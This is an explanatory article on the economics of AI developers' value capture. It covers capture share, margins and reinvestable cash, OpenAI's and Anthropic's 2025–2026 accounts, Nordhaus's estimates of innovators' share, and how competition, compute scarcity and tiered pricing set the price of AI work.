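# How much of the value created by AI developers capture as revenue they can reinvest

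## Value created, revenue and cash that can be reinvested

Model developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train AI models and sell access to them. To train better models and serve more customers, they need more compute, meaning chips and the data centers that house them. They can pay for it from their sales or with money from investors and lenders. If AI does a trillion dollars' worth of work in a year, developers can spend far less than that trillion on more compute, because users and other businesses keep part of the value and developers have other bills to pay out of the rest.

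Here, value created means the most that users would pay for the work the AI does. The price of the next-best alternative usually limits this amount. For example, a client who can get a contract reviewed for $400 will not pay $500 for an AI review of the same quality. Users normally pay less than their maximum, and economists call the difference consumer surplus. Much AI reaches users through a deploying firm, a business that buys AI to do its own work or to build a product it sells. That firm keeps some of the value too. The developer's revenue is what its own customers pay it, and the capture share is that revenue divided by the value created.

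Developers can't reinvest all of their revenue. Gross margin is the fraction of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product, which for an AI model is mostly inference (running the finished model to answer requests). Operating profit is what remains after also subtracting salaries, marketing, administration, and research and development, including training the next model. Reinvestable cash is the revenue left after running costs and payments to partners, before the developer buys more compute. It can be larger than operating profit because operating profit is also reduced by training compute, which the developer buys with reinvestable cash, and by pay in shares, which uses no cash. A company can therefore report a loss because it has reinvested heavily.

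### A contract review

The numbers in this example are invented. A contract review used to cost a client $400. A law firm that uses AI now charges $100 for an equally good one and pays the developer $20. The developer spends $12 of that $20 on compute to run the model and $3 on other running costs.

| Where the value goes | Amount | Share of the $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Client, as consumer surplus | $300 | 75% |
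| Law firm | $80 | 20% |
| Suppliers of compute | $12 | 3% |
| Developer's other running costs | $3 | 0.75% |
| Developer, as reinvestable cash | $5 | 1.25% |

The capture share is 5%, and the developer can reinvest 1.25% of the value created. If all AI work followed this pattern, a trillion dollars of value would bring developers $50 billion in revenue and leave them $12.5 billion for more compute.

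The example leaves out the law firm's own costs. If a lawyer spent $50 worth of time checking the review, the firm would keep $30 instead of $80, and the developer would still receive $20. The $400 is a more serious simplification, because it measures value correctly only for clients who would have bought the review at the old price. A small business that would never have paid more than $150 gains $50 at the new price, and the developer's $20 is then about 13% of the value created. As cheap AI brings in more such customers, valuing all of the work at its old price will overstate the value created and understate the share that developers capture.

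The capture share also differs from the developer's share of spending, which is 20% in the example because clients spend $100 and the developer receives $20. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, used spending to examine what could justify the prices at which investors bought into OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in 2026. If the world spent a hypothetical $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, the two companies together would need 55.8% of it under one set of financial assumptions and 14.7% under a more favorable set. Their share of the value created would be lower in either case, because that value also includes consumer surplus.

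### A high margin is not a high capture share

A margin compares what the developer keeps with its revenue. The capture share compares its revenue with the value created. Both enter into the amount available for compute:

reinvestable cash = value created × capture share × cash margin

The cash margin is reinvestable cash divided by revenue, which here is $5 out of $20, or 25%. So $400 × 5% × 25% gives the $5 of reinvestable cash.

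Capture share and cash margin can change independently. If running costs in the example fell from $15 to $2 and the developer kept its price at $20, its cash margin would rise to 90% but its capture share would stay at 5%. If the developer instead bypassed the law firm, sold reviews directly to clients for $100, and hired lawyers to check them at $82 per review, its capture share would rise to 25%. But after paying for the lawyers, $12 of compute and $3 of other costs, it would have $3 left per review, compared with $5 as a supplier. Peterson makes the same point about real developers, who could raise their share of customers' spending but lower their cash margin by moving into the delivery of services. Anthropic has taken a step in that direction by committing $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who build AI systems together with customers.

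A developer's cash can also grow while its capture share shrinks. If the compute cost of one review falls from $12 to $6 and the developer cuts its price from $20 to $17, the capture share drops to 4.25%, but the cash left over rises from $5 to $8. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) formally models a developer that sells to firms that adapt its AI model for consumers. In that setting, a fall in compute costs always raises both the developer's profit and consumer surplus.

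### The same measures in real accounts

Company accounts reveal little about the share of value that developers capture, because the value created can't be observed directly, but they do show how much revenue, profit and cash can differ. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates these figures for OpenAI from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, for a gross margin of roughly 30%. Staff, marketing and administration cost another $1.7 billion, so OpenAI about broke even before research and development. It also owed around 20% of its revenue to Microsoft, which had supplied it with money and computing capacity, and this pushed it into a loss. Most of the staff cost was paid in shares, so the cash position was somewhat better than the profit figure. Even so, these sales left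 little or nothing for new compute, while research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release had cost about $5 billion.

The margin depends heavily on whether it includes the cost of serving free users. OpenAI lets most people use ChatGPT for free, and Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that paying users accounted for about $4.5 billion of the more than $8 billion it spent on inference in 2025. The company's internal "compute margin", which Fortune (2025) described, subtracts only the cost of serving paying users. On revenue of about $13.1 billion, that method gives a margin of about 66%, compared with 33% when all inference is counted, though OpenAI's cash is the same under both methods. Free users also affect the capture share, because they get value from the model but bring in no revenue apart from advertising.

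Training costs cause a similar split. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were each stating their profitability both with and without these costs. Profitability without training costs shows whether a finished model pays for its own operation, but not whether the business can continue without outside money, since a developer that stops training soon has an outdated model to sell. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) accounts for this by treating a trained model as a depreciating capital asset and subtracting both its yearly loss of value and inference costs from revenue.

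Anthropic's accounts are better documented, because the company published them in October and November 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In the first nine months of the year it had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104.0 billion. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that $94.3 billion of that loss came from convertible notes and similar contracts, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though the company pays out nothing. The operating loss was only $1.3 billion. Operating cash flow was positive, at $6.6 billion, according to the research firm Sacra.

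Of these figures, that $6.6 billion, about 20 cents per dollar of revenue, is the closest to reinvestable cash. It is what remained after Anthropic paid for compute and infrastructure, an expense of $18.8 billion over the nine months that Sacra notes covers more than serving customers. Whatever part went to training should count as reinvestable cash, so $6.6 billion is too low. On the other hand, Anthropic earned $2.4 billion in interest on cash and investments that came mostly from investors, not sales. Analysts often quote free cash flow instead, which also subtracts equipment purchases. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts it at about $3.45 billion for the first half of 2026, after only $482 million in capital spending.

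Capital spending was so low because Anthropic mostly rented its compute. It has begun to lease equipment directly, which affects the profit it reports. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that accountants count rented capacity as an expense as soon as it becomes available, but treat the new leases more like investments and spread their cost over time. A developer that rents and one that leases could therefore report different profits even if they had the same chips and customers.

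Margins at this early stage also change quickly. Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs do not follow its sales from month to month. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew 144% and compute costs grew 64%, and the company made its first operating profit, $974 million. In the third quarter, revenue grew 47% and compute costs grew 77%, and it lost $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute and a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. For customers who would have bought the same amount anyway, a price cut moves part of the value created from the developer to them without changing the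 total.

A developer's reported revenue also depends on how it counts sales made through other companies. According to Peterson, 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales as fees. Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue and the fee as a cost. A developer that counted only what it received after the fee would appear to capture a smaller share of the value and earn a higher margin, but it would have the same cash.

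### The self-financing loop and takeoff

The size of the reinvestable part matters most to a particular idea of how AI grows. In a self-financing compute loop, AI earns revenue, the developer spends the revenue on compute, and the added compute earns more revenue. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, described the company's growth in these terms: "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." By Friar's figures, OpenAI's compute rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its revenue run rate went from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. (A run rate is recent revenue multiplied up to a yearly figure. For a company growing this fast it runs well ahead of actual revenue, which for 2025 was about $13.1 billion.)

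Compute and revenue grew together, but revenue covered only part of the cost of compute. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025 and about $8.8 billion running its models. Investors covered much of the gap. The research group Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole because both their revenue and their funding grew.

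Takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement, or economic growth, far beyond past rates. Developers no longer treat this as a remote prospect. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A takeoff may require much more compute. To the extent that developers pay for it out of sales, the share of value they capture helps determine how much of the value AI creates this year turns into compute next year. At the 5% share in the invented example, a trillion dollars of work pays for $12.5 billion of compute, while a 20% share with the same cash margin pays for $50 billion. Innovators have usually captured a small share of what their inventions were worth, so the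 low figure is plausible.

### Funds and incentive

Captured value affects compute spending both as a source of funds and as an incentive. Developers can use cash from this year's sales to buy chips this year, and the prospect of capturing value later makes it worthwhile to buy chips now, whoever provides the money. An argument about one effect does not necessarily apply to the other.

Anthropic has so far received much more money from investors than from its operations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, compared with $3.9 billion of operating cash flow in the first half of 2026. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, about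 nine times the cash its operations had generated in nine months.

Buyers of such shares are paying for value they expect the companies to capture later. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Before that total was public, Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimated from the company's first filing that its annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending on compute. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (June 2026) described the developers' profit from owning scarce models as "prospective rather than realised" because the leading companies were running at a loss. Anthropic's cash flow has since turned out to be positive, so that description is too sweeping, but it still fits most of what investors are paying for.

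A developer with plenty of cash has little commercial reason to buy more compute if it expects rivals to match its next model and push prices down to running costs. A developer that has the incentive but not the cash must persuade outside investors to provide it. Peterson calculated how much revenue would justify valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. If investors require a return of 15% a year and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as free cash, their combined revenue must reach $2.79 trillion in the tenth year. With a required return of 10% and a margin of 40%, $733 billion is enough. In the more demanding case, about three quarters of the companies' calculated value comes from cash they would earn after the tenth year, so the incentive to buy compute today depends largely on what developers will be able to charge in the late 2030s and beyond.

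## Why innovators usually keep a small share of the value

Appropriability is economists' term for how much of an innovation's value the innovator can keep as profit. It is usually low, because other people can copy an idea and any number of them can use it at once. Every haulage company can use a better way of planning routes, for example, and copying the method normally costs much less than inventing it. Once several companies have it, they compete for customers by cutting prices until prices are close to costs, and buyers receive nearly all of the gain.

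*It's tough turning ideas into gold* (Harford, 2015) gives the example of Venetian glass. Venice kept its glassmakers together on the island of Murano and forbade them to leave the state on pain of death. The people who knew how to make the glass profited while they could keep the method secret. But some glassmakers risked leaving, because they could expect to grow rich in a city with no competitors. Glass is now so cheap that people throw away the bottles their water comes in.

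### How Nordhaus estimated the share

William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimates how much of the gain from innovation US producers kept between 1948 and 2001. Nobody records the profit on each invention, so he inferred the share from official statistics for the nonfarm business sector. He measured innovation by the growth of multifactor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, and profitability by the income of capital owners divided by total costs. The more of the gain innovators kept, rather than being forced by competition to pass it on in lower prices, the more this margin would rise when productivity grew fast.

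His model starts with a single innovation. Suppose competing firms make a product for $100 and sell it for $100, and one firm then finds a way to make it for $90. If that firm can keep a fraction α of the saving, it charges

new price = new cost + α × (old cost − new cost)

With α at 7%, the price is $90.70. The firm earns 70 cents on each unit and buyers save $9.30. Nordhaus calls the 70 cents Schumpeterian profit, after Joseph Schumpeter, an economist who studied innovation.

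Such profits fade as patents expire, rivals imitate the method and better products appear. Nordhaus assumed that the fraction shrinks at a steady rate λ, so that after θ years the firm keeps αe^(−λθ) of the saving. If productivity grows steadily at a rate h, the profits from old and new innovations together add up to

extra margin = α × h / (λ − h)

Faster innovation raises this margin and faster imitation lowers it. The statistics show how margins moved with productivity growth, so Nordhaus could work out α once he had chosen a value for λ.

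Nordhaus did this in eight ways, using both yearly figures and ten-year averages. His estimates of α ranged from 5.9% to 10.4%, and he took 7% as his central value. The decay of 20% a year is an assumption. It fits the evidence on how long owners keep renewing their patents, but Nordhaus notes there is no consensus, with estimates from 10% to 25%. When he tried to estimate the decay from year-to-year changes, he got negative rates, which make no sense. He blamed the business cycle, which moves productivity and profits together for reasons unrelated to innovation.

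To get from 7% in the first year to a share of the innovation's whole value, Nordhaus used a discount rate of 10% a year and economic growth of 3%. His answer is 2.2%. He does not print the formula, but a simple calculation comes close. Suppose an innovation saves society $1 a year forever. At a discount rate r, that stream of savings is worth 1/r today. The innovator's part starts at 7 cents and shrinks by 20% a year, so it is worth 0.07/(r + 0.20). Dividing the second amount by the first gives

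lifetime share = α × r / (r + λ) = 0.07 × 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20) = 2.3%

If the yearly saving grows by 3% a year instead of staying constant, the same method gives 1.8%. Nordhaus's own range, across all his estimates, is 1.3% to 3.3%. (Harford quotes his estimate as 3.7%.)

The assumed decay rate affects the result less than one might expect. Nordhaus re-estimated α for other decay rates, and the table shows one of his eight versions, with the lifetime share calculated with the formula above.

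| Assumed decay per year | Estimated first-year share | Lifetime share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 15.7% | 3.1% |

If profits fade faster, innovators must have started with a larger share to earn the profits that appear in the statistics. The faster fade and the larger starting share largely offset each other, so the finding that innovators keep little depends mainly on how weakly margins responded to productivity growth over half a century.

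### What the 2.2% measures

Nordhaus counts only profit above a normal return, which is what investors could expect elsewhere for the same risk. Research that just repays its cost with a normal return adds nothing to his figure. Society pays considerably more for innovation than this profit, because buyers also cover the cost of making the product and of the research behind it. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) therefore understates the payment when it uses his estimate to conclude that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit.

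In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) compared actual growth in income per person with growth in an imagined economy where innovation had stopped. Their baseline estimate is about $13.30 of benefit for each dollar of research and development, as reported in Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026). If funders got back only their money plus a normal return, they would receive about 7.5% of the benefit, but their share on Nordhaus's measure would be zero.

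For the same reason, 2.2% is not an estimate of the capture share. In the invented contract review example, the capture share was 5%, but only the part of the $5 left after running costs that exceeded the cost of training plus a normal return would count as Schumpeterian profit. Anthropic captured some of the value it created in the first nine months of 2026, but it made an operating loss, partly because it was training models it will sell later, and so was not yet earning an above-normal profit. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) blur this distinction when they cite Nordhaus's figure, as "around 3%", to support a comparison between AI companies' revenue and the value to users.

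The estimate also covers more than a developer's share, because Nordhaus used the profits of the whole business sector. Applied to AI, his method would count the extra profits of chip makers, cloud companies and firms that deploy AI, as well as those of developers.

An average over all innovation can't forecast the result for one industry either. Nordhaus observes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial fraction of the value of new medicines, while farming has had very rapid productivity growth without high profits for farmers or equipment makers. Some innovations, such as better weather forecasts, earn their originators almost nothing. Foreign inventions also distort the average, since they can raise US productivity while the profits go abroad. His formula is an approximation for small improvements and ignores the extra sales that a lower price brings, which could be substantial if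 AI cuts the cost of a task by three quarters.

For a developer that wants to buy compute, the lifetime share is less useful than the share it receives each year. In Nordhaus's central case an innovator keeps 7% at first, 2.6% after five years and 0.9% after ten. When new innovations add value at a fast-growing rate, most of the value in use is recent and the overall share stays near the starting level. If g is the growth rate of the value that new innovations add, the share of all value in a given year is

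yearly share = α × g / (g + λ)

This is 5.4% if the value added doubles every year, and 0.9% if it grows 3% a year. On these assumptions, an industry's profits during a boom are a poor guide to what it will keep once growth slows.

### The alchemist fallacy

If someone found a cheap way to turn lead into gold and others learned the method, gold would soon be cheap, so the inventor would be mistaken to expect immense wealth. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, a revised version of his study, Nordhaus (2005) blamed this mistake for the 1990s bubble in technology shares.

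In the 2004 version, Nordhaus supposed that computers, software and communications made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy, or $500 billion of output, and that their productivity grew by 15% a year. That adds $75 billion of benefit in the first year. If entrepreneurs kept 90% of such gains and rivals eroded them only slowly, the companies' value would rise by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual increase between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 7%, it would rise by $410 billion. A footnote gives the higher share as 50% instead of 90%, which is still far above his estimates.

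So investors could have been right about the technology and still have paid about fourteen times too much for the excess profits. The example does not prove they did, because different assumptions about growth and discounting would also change the value. But Nordhaus had more specific reasons to doubt that the companies could keep 90%, or even half. New firms could enter easily. The online shop eToys had a good idea, but the established chain Toys "R" Us quickly adopted it, and both later went bankrupt. Information is also expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Imitating the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had once required scholars, editors and a major publishing effort, but by 2004 companies could produce and distribute an encyclopedia very cheaply on a disc or online.

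His data end in 2001, before social networks and other large online platforms. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo attribute the profitability of many later software companies to network effects, such as people staying on Facebook because their friends are there. The 1990s investors who expected durable profits from software were therefore right about some companies. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that AI developers can hold on to customers in a similar way.

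### Social and private returns to research

Other economists have studied individual firms, comparing what a company earns from its research (the private return) with what that research adds to total output (the social return). A company's research can help firms that use similar technology, because they learn from it, and hurt firms that sell similar products, because they lose customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects using data on US firms. They measured similarity in technology by the fields in which firms patented, and similarity in products by the industries in which firms made their sales. To establish cause and effect, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter how much firms spend on research. They concluded that the social return was at least twice the private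 return.

In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018), Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and nearly three times as many firms. They estimated a social return of 57.7% and a private return of 13.6%, compared with 55.0% and 20.7% in the original study. A social return of 57.7% means that adding a dollar to the stock of research raises total output by about 58 cents a year.

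By the formula Lucking and colleagues use, only about 3.5 of the 13.6 points come from the firm's own higher productivity. The other 10 come from business it takes from competitors, which brings no gain to society as a whole. Dividing 13.6 by 57.7, which gives 24%, therefore doesn't measure the share of value that innovators keep. The split between the 3.5 and the 10 points depends on their assumption that half of the damage to competitors is lost output and the other half lower prices. They also treat all firms as alike in size and in their links with one another.

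These returns can be much higher than 2.2% without contradicting Nordhaus, because they include the normal return that he leaves out and describe additional research by companies that already do a lot of it. They also help explain why companies invest when they keep little of the value they create. A developer may find it worthwhile to buy compute to take customers from a competitor, even if the new model is only slightly more useful to those customers.

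Firms also license and sell technology to each other. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, found that counting these deals narrows the gap between social and private returns. Earlier studies had treated all spread of technology as unpaid. The correction matters for AI because developers charge other businesses for access to their models.

### How well AI labor fits the pattern

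AI models lose their lead much faster than the innovations Nordhaus studied lost their profits. At a decay of 20% a year, an innovator's share halves in about three and a half years. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5's base model within three months, according to Sevilla and colleagues, and OpenAI released a successor after four. OpenAI's gross profit in those four months was less than half of what it spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. Some of that research will also improve later models, so the comparison somewhat understates the return on that spending.

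Suppose competition halves a developer's share of the value of each improvement every four months. Even if the developer started with 50%, it would capture only 2.3% of the improvement's lifetime value, discounted at 10% a year, which is about the same as Nordhaus's average. But developers keep releasing new models. If the value added by new improvements doubled every year, the same developer would receive 12.5% of the value that all its improvements produced in any given year. The rapid loss of profits from each improvement is therefore a stronger argument against lasting profits from one model than against a substantial yearly income for a developer that stays ahead.

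Staying ahead is expensive, and customers can leave easily. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that a business that buys AI through a programming interface can switch providers by changing a setting, that the leading models are close in ability, and that open-weight models limit what developers can charge. They compare the developers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI's chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had spent all its revenue from the scanner on staying ahead of competitors.

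High entry costs help established AI developers by limiting competition. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a competitor needs about 80 times as much money as it would have needed five years earlier. Few companies can raise that much, and Sevilla and colleagues note that industries with few sellers often make high profits. But established developers face the same rising costs, so Garicano and Saa-Requejo think these companies can't stop investing and collect their profits.

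High entry costs are therefore better evidence for a high capture share than for a high share in Nordhaus's sense. For developers to survive without outside money, customers must eventually pay enough to cover training, which raises revenue relative to value, but developers may still earn no more than a normal return. That can be enough for the self-financing loop, because spending on training compute is reinvestment. EMI also reinvested its revenue until it could no longer keep up.

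Secrecy, Venice's first line of defense, is also easier for AI developers than for the makers of an encyclopedia on a disc. Developers can sell a model's output without giving customers a copy of the model, and they can keep their training methods secret. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that one developer could pull ahead with a secret method, but the small gaps between leading models so far suggest that rivals learn such methods, or find other ways to get similar results, fairly quickly. A developer might gain a more durable advantage if heavy use improved its models, as more searches improved Google's results. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think this could happen in coding. They are more doubtful about other fields, because the most useful data usually stay with the customer, and contracts often forbid the developer to train on them.

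AI differs most clearly from most information goods in its need for compute. An extra copy of an encyclopedia costs almost nothing, but every task an AI model performs takes time on a chip. A competitor with an equally good model can't take all of a developer's customers unless it has the chips to serve them. A shortage of chips therefore slows the fall in prices that normally transfers the gains from an innovation to buyers.

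Developers do not necessarily keep the money that scarcity brings in. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that scarcity mainly enriches the companies that design and make chips and memory. They also note that the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC have rationed supplies instead of charging as much as buyers would pay. A developer that secured capacity early, on such terms, can keep part of the scarcity value, but one that needs more at short notice may have to pay heavily, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

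## How competition between models sets the price of AI labor

The price a developer can charge for a task depends mainly on how good rival models are and whether anyone has spare chips. Four simplified cases with invented numbers show how this works, though real markets mix them.

### Equal models with spare capacity

Suppose two developers have equally good models, each task costs $1 to run, and both have idle chips. A customer values the task at $100. If one developer charges $20, the other can charge $19 and take its customers, and the first can then charge $18. Each developer can profit from undercutting the other as long as the price is above $1, so the price ends up close to $1 and customers keep almost all of the value. Neither developer recovers what it spent on training, but this doesn't give them a reason to stop cutting prices, because that money is gone whether or not they make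 another sale.

The market for hosting open-weight models comes closest to this case, because any company with enough chips can download such a model and sell access to it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies AI prices using data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models each had at least ten sellers. Open-weight models were about 87% cheaper than closed models with the same score on an index of benchmark tests. Their prices also changed more often, in 10.5% of weeks compared with 0.9% for closed models, weighted by use.

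Even here, hosts of the same model charged quite different prices, and faster hosts tended to charge more. When a host cut its price by 1%, customers bought only about 1.1% more from it, whereas in the simple case it would win every customer. The estimate comes from day-to-day changes, though, and some customers probably take longer to switch.

### A better model against a cheap fallback

Now suppose one model is better than the rest. A task is worth $100 to the customer if the best model does it and $90 if an open-weight model does it, and the open-weight model costs $1. Choosing the open-weight model leaves the customer $89 better off. The best model has to leave the customer at least as much, so its developer can charge at most $11:

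highest price = price of fallback + (value with best model − value with fallback)

If the best model's developer can charge at most $11 for work worth $100, and the model costs $3 to run, the developer keeps up to $8. Making the open-weight fallback free would only lower the price limit to $10, but raising the value of its work from $90 to $98 would lower the limit to $3, leaving the developer with nothing after running costs. A developer can charge more only for the part of an improvement that rivals lack. If both models improve so that their work is worth $200 and $190, the limit stays at $11, and the share of value the developer captures as revenue falls from 11% to 5.5%.

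The gap in quality between models varies by task. Two models may translate a menu equally well, but the cheaper one may fail at a long programming job, in which case its low price doesn't limit what the developer of the better model can charge for that job. Developers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimization. Most use went to models well below the best available in quality, which suggests that for many tasks the extra quality was not worth its price.

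The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* argues that a developer facing a cheap open-weight rival does best by cutting prices for customers who place a moderate value on AI. Customers who value AI less take the open-weight model, and those who value it more stay with the developer. Open-weight models can therefore lower prices without selling much. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell to 25% by December.

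Buyers can still fall back on an open-weight model even if nobody earns back the cost of training it. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model. Patience (2026) points out in *Patience on AI* that Meta makes no money from it directly.

### Scarce compute

Suppose the models are equal again, but all the chips together can handle only 1 million tasks a day, and customers would buy 4 million if the price equaled the running cost of $1 per task. Developers gain nothing by undercutting each other, because a developer whose chips are all busy can't serve the customers it would win. The price rises until customers want only 1 million tasks. If doubling the price cuts purchases to a quarter, the price settles at $2, and developers together earn $1 million a day above their running costs.

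More chips would reduce this income. With enough chips for 2 million tasks a day, the price falls to about $1.41. Revenue rises from $2 million to $2.8 million a day, but income after running costs falls from $1 million to $830,000. With enough for 4 million tasks, the price is back at $1, which just covers running costs. A single developer may still gain by expanding, because it collects the income from the new tasks while its rivals bear part of the loss from the lower price.

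Better software increases the supply of tokens, just as more chips do. If each chip produces twice as many tokens, the price per token can fall by half while the income from each chip stays the same. Falling token prices therefore don't prove that a shortage has ended.

A chip shortage also makes open-weight models more expensive to use, because they run on the same kinds of chips as the best model. Since open-weight models are the customer's fallback, their higher price raises the limit on what the best model's developer can charge.

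### A single seller with one price

A developer with no close rival can choose its price, but if it charges everyone the same, users still keep much of the value. How much they keep depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose the elasticity is the same number, e, at every price and is greater than 1. If p is the price and A is a constant that reflects the size of the market, then

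quantity = A / p^e

revenue = p × quantity = A / p^(e−1)

Users who would have paid more than p keep the difference as consumer surplus. To find the total, integrate the quantity over all prices x above p:

consumer surplus = ∫ A / x^e dx, from p to infinity = A / [(e−1) × p^(e−1)] = revenue / (e−1)

The value created is revenue plus consumer surplus, which comes to revenue × e/(e−1). Dividing revenue by that value gives

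capture share = (e−1) / e

This holds at any price. With such a demand curve, a price cut raises or lowers revenue and value in the same proportion.

The price does affect how much of the revenue is profit. If each task costs c to run, profit is (p − c) × A / p^e. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the most profitable price, p = c × e/(e−1). At that price, profit is 1/e of revenue, so

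profit / value created = (e−1)/e × 1/e = (e−1) / e²

This fraction is largest when e = 2, where it equals one quarter. For example, suppose a task costs $1 to run and A is 400. The developer charges $2 and sells 100 tasks, for revenue of $200. Consumer surplus is also $200, so the value created is $400. The developer spends $100 running the tasks and keeps the other $100, which is one quarter of the value created.

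| Elasticity | Capture share | Profit as share of revenue | Profit as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 91% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 22% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 16% |

At a low elasticity, much of the value goes to a few users who would pay enormous sums, and a single price high enough to capture that value would drive everyone else away. At a high elasticity, customers have little surplus, but they leave so readily when the price rises that the developer can charge little more than its running costs. Profit here means revenue minus running costs, so the developer still has to pay for training out of it.

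The ceiling of one quarter depends on the shape of this demand curve, which assumes that some users would pay any price. In reality, they could hire a person or use another model. If the elasticity is 1.1 but nobody would pay more than ten times the going price, the capture share is about 33% instead of 9%, and profit is 30% of the value. If demand instead falls in a straight line to zero as the price rises, and running costs are negligible, a single seller keeps two thirds of the value. A seller that charges everyone the same price therefore always leaves users some of the value, but it can sometimes keep more than a quarter.

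### Tiers and payment by result

A developer can keep more of the value it creates if it charges different customers different prices. Say a lawyer would pay $100 for a task and a student $10. The developer can collect $110 with separate prices, but at most $100 with a single price, all of it from the lawyer. To charge separate prices, it has to stop the lawyer from buying the student's cheaper version, usually by making that version slower or less capable.

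Developers already charge much more for faster and more capable models. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) noted in *AI Value Capture* that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a faster version of its Opus model. Anthropic announced the more capable Mythos at five times the price of Opus, and Nishball and colleagues wrote that they would pay six times the standard Mythos price for a fast version. Their analysis was published by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm that sells its work to investors. By September 2026, OpenAI's price per token for its largest model, Astra, was 100 times that of its smallest, Luna. Larger and faster models also cost more to run, so only part of these price differences is extra margin.

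Subscriptions also let developers charge smaller organizations less than larger ones for the same work. Organizations with more than a few hundred users normally pay by the token. In Oman Observer's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?*, Treadwell, of the company Elisity, estimated that the company's AI spending would quadruple if it had to pay that way. It would then have to reconsider its use of AI. The cheaper subscription therefore brings in revenue that developers would lose by charging everyone the higher price.

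A developer could go further and charge for each completed result based on the result's value to the customer. If it could do this perfectly in the example with an elasticity of 2, it would serve every customer willing to pay at least $1, completing 400 tasks worth $800. After $400 of running costs, it would keep $400, or half of the value created. Peterson notes that OpenAI's chief financial officer has proposed licensing and payment by outcome. For instance, a developer whose model helped discover a drug might receive payments at each stage of development and royalties on sales. The announcements Peterson examined do not give the financial terms.

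Developers who charge by result still face competition. A customer with a $1 fallback for a task will pay at most $11 for the better model, whether the developer charges by token or by result.

### Falling prices and new competitors

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model comparable to GPT-4 became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports a much smaller fall of nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest way to match an old model, while the OECD's index measures quality-adjusted prices across all language models.

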